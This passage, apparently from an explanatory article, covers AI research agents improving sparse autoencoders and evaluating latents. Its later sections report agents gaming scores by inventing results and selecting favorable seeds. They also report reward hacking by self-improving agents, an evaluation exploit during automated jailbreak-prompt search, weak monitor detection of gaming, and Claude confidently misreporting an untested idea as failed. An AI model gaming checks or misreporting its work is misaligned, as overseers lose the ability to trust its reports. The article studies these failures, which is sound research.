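Kramár and colleagues also measured how much selecting a seed helps. For each design, they trained 100 probes and picked the best one on the selection data. Compared with the median probe, this lowered the test loss by 0.008 on average, though by only 0.003 for the typical design. Changing the design helped much more. The median loss was 0.064 for a simple linear probe and 0.025 for the best design. A lucky seed can therefore give a slightly better probe, but it doesn't make the design better. The same applies to SAEs, and the SAE we keep is better only if the luck was in its training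 rather than in the measurement.

### Which of Claude's gains could be noise

Luck in individual runs is unlikely to explain most of Claude's improvement. At 20 minutes per SAE, one GPU can train about a hundred SAEs in a day and a half. For the best of a hundred equally good SAEs to gain 0.09 in F1 by luck, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 0.036, which would be very high for a benchmark designed to detect small differences between architectures. But a small gain, such as the one from the TERM loss, could easily be luck.

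Another commenter had set several Claude agents the same task two weeks earlier, and they also made large gains, reaching an F1 of 0.989 with a different method. After the SAE has selected its active latents, the method checks each one and switches it off if the reconstruction would be no worse without it. This removed about a third of the active latents and required no retraining.

The two-dimensional example shows why this can help. With $b$ and $c$ both active, the squared error was 18.7. Switching off $b$ leaves only $c$ active and reduces the error to 0.09. In this case the change improves both sparsity and reconstruction, so a frontier score would reward it, as would a score based on true features.

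The bigger worry is that both agents fitted their methods to one synthetic data set. Training with more seeds would not reveal this problem, because every seed uses the same features with the same correlations. Chanin suspects that Claude fitted its methods to the data set to some extent, and planned to test the changes on synthetic models with different properties. A commenter suggested having a second Claude search for data on which the new methods fail.

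Chanin agreed that some of the gains were probably noise, but argued that a search could be worthwhile even if 90% of what it found was noise, as long as the rest was insightful. This argument is stronger when checking the findings costs little, as it does on synthetic data. On language models, Chanin estimates that properly testing a single change can easily cost more than $1,000 in compute, because it takes several seeds and several values of L0. If one finding in ten is real, testing all ten to identify it could cost about $10,000.

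### What happened on language models

The first tests on language models were inconclusive. The LISTA encoder seemed to break when it fed back 30% of the error, and when it fed back less, Chanin could not distinguish its effect from noise. A change could also raise one measure, such as TPP, while lowering another, such as SCR. Chanin thinks sorting by frequency is almost certainly an improvement but has not been able to prove it.

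Claude's own conclusions could not reliably replace such tests. In one sprint, a bug kept the code from testing the idea, but Claude confidently reported that the idea didn't work. It found the mistake only after Chanin told it to check whether the code was running. An error like this can't raise the score or be detected from it, but it can make an agent abandon a good design.

Claude also tended to keep building on the first changes that worked, and needed prompting to try something very different. Chanin thought that seeing the reports from earlier sprints might cause this, and suggested hiding them or generating ideas separately. Lange and colleagues' system has a similar option, which periodically clears the agents' history but keeps the best program.

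### How often research agents game their scores

Studies of other research tasks report very different rates of gaming, partly because they define it differently. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that agents rarely gamed machine-learning tasks when the instructions explicitly prohibited it. The cases it found included made-up results and the selection of favorable random seeds. Choosing the best seed produces the same score whether the agent does it knowingly and hides it, which is gaming, or doesn't realize that it is selecting noise.

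Gaming is also hard to find afterward. Li and colleagues collected 169 transcripts that contained gaming, including 128 into which they had inserted artificial cases. A typical transcript had 264 commands, only one of which was part of the gaming. Claude Opus 5, the best of the language models they tested as monitors, reached an F1 of only 0.65 at identifying the gaming commands.

In one study, reward hacking declined even though no one optimized for that. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, let an agent rewrite its own code for eight days and kept the versions that did best on hidden evaluations. They then had several versions speed up small programs for graphics chips, a task not used in the selection. They classified 55% of the original agent's cases as reward hacking, compared with 32% for the final agent and 39% for an agent engineered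 by people.

There were only 38 cases per agent, so the difference between 32% and 39% could easily be chance. Srikanth and colleagues also counted a case as reward hacking when a speedup measured in isolation did not carry over to real training. That can happen without intent to cheat and is closer to honest optimization of a flawed score. Srikanth and colleagues don't know which changes caused the decline. One plausible contributor is an instruction to prefer robust solutions because hidden data would decide the score, which the agent had added to its own prompts.

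Kramár and colleagues saw a clearer exploit when they used AlphaEvolve to write prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Some of the prompts were so long that they crashed the server, and the evaluation counted a missing response as a success. They fixed this by counting missing responses as failures. They describe the exploit as unintentional and recommend starting with small runs to find such loopholes.

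Researchers also try to rule out exploits in advance. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), an agent redesigns regression models to be easier to interpret, and its prompt forbids hard-coding the test answers without building a model. For SAEs, Lange and colleagues relied more on the design of the evaluation. The agent's code has access only to training activations. After training, it outputs the encoder and decoder weights, and a separate program runs them on new data, so the agent can't submit a stored copy of an activation as a reconstruction. These precautions protect the measurement of reconstruction error, but they don't prevent mixed or absorbed latents, which lower that error without any cheating.

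### Can agents inspect a dictionary themselves?

If agents could judge latents reliably, they might notice such defects even when the score doesn't reflect them. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler version of this skill. Agents received one of 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or tax filings, and had to find the best latent for it among the 131,072 in an already trained Gemma Scope SAE. They could write their own test texts and see which latents fired on them. The researchers then compared each agent's choice with a latent selected by experts.

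The two most important measures here are selectivity and the steering score. Selectivity measures how well the latent's activity separates texts with the concept from other texts, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The steering score measures how much more of the concept appears in a model's output when it is steered with the latent than in a baseline output. The baseline is either the unchanged model or the model steered in a random direction, whichever shows more of the concept.

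| | Best agent | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | 92.9 (Kimi K3) | 98.9 |
| Steering | 31.5 (Grok 4.6) | 57.8 |

The best agent's latents were almost as selective as the experts'. Given one text with the concept and one without, they responded more strongly to the text with the concept about 96% of the time, compared with 99% for the experts' latents. The gap in steering was much larger, but the comparison may favor the experts because some of their latents came from public examples of successful steering. The researchers also set the steering strength for the agents' latents to avoid garbled output, while the experts' latents kept a strength fixed in advance.

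The agents often designed good tests. When Claude Opus 5 looked for a "cat" latent, it found one that fired at 33 on sentences about cats. It then tried the phrase "Copycat killer". The latent fired at 44, so Claude rejected it for detecting the letters "cat" rather than the animal.

Agents also misread their own results. While searching for a Portuguese latent, Claude Opus 5 submitted one that had fired more strongly on the English translation of a sentence (4.5) than on the Portuguese version (3.8). For clinical symptoms, GLM-5.2 chose a latent that fired at 70 on a medical history with no symptoms, and dismissed this response as negligible.

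Some mistakes appeared only on texts the agents had not written. Three agents chose Portuguese latents that did not fire on an ordinary Portuguese sentence about rain. Absorption could cause this failure, though Tan and colleagues did not test for it. Checking its own dictionary for absorption would be harder for an agent than the task in this benchmark, because nobody would tell it which concept each latent should represent or which exceptions to look for.
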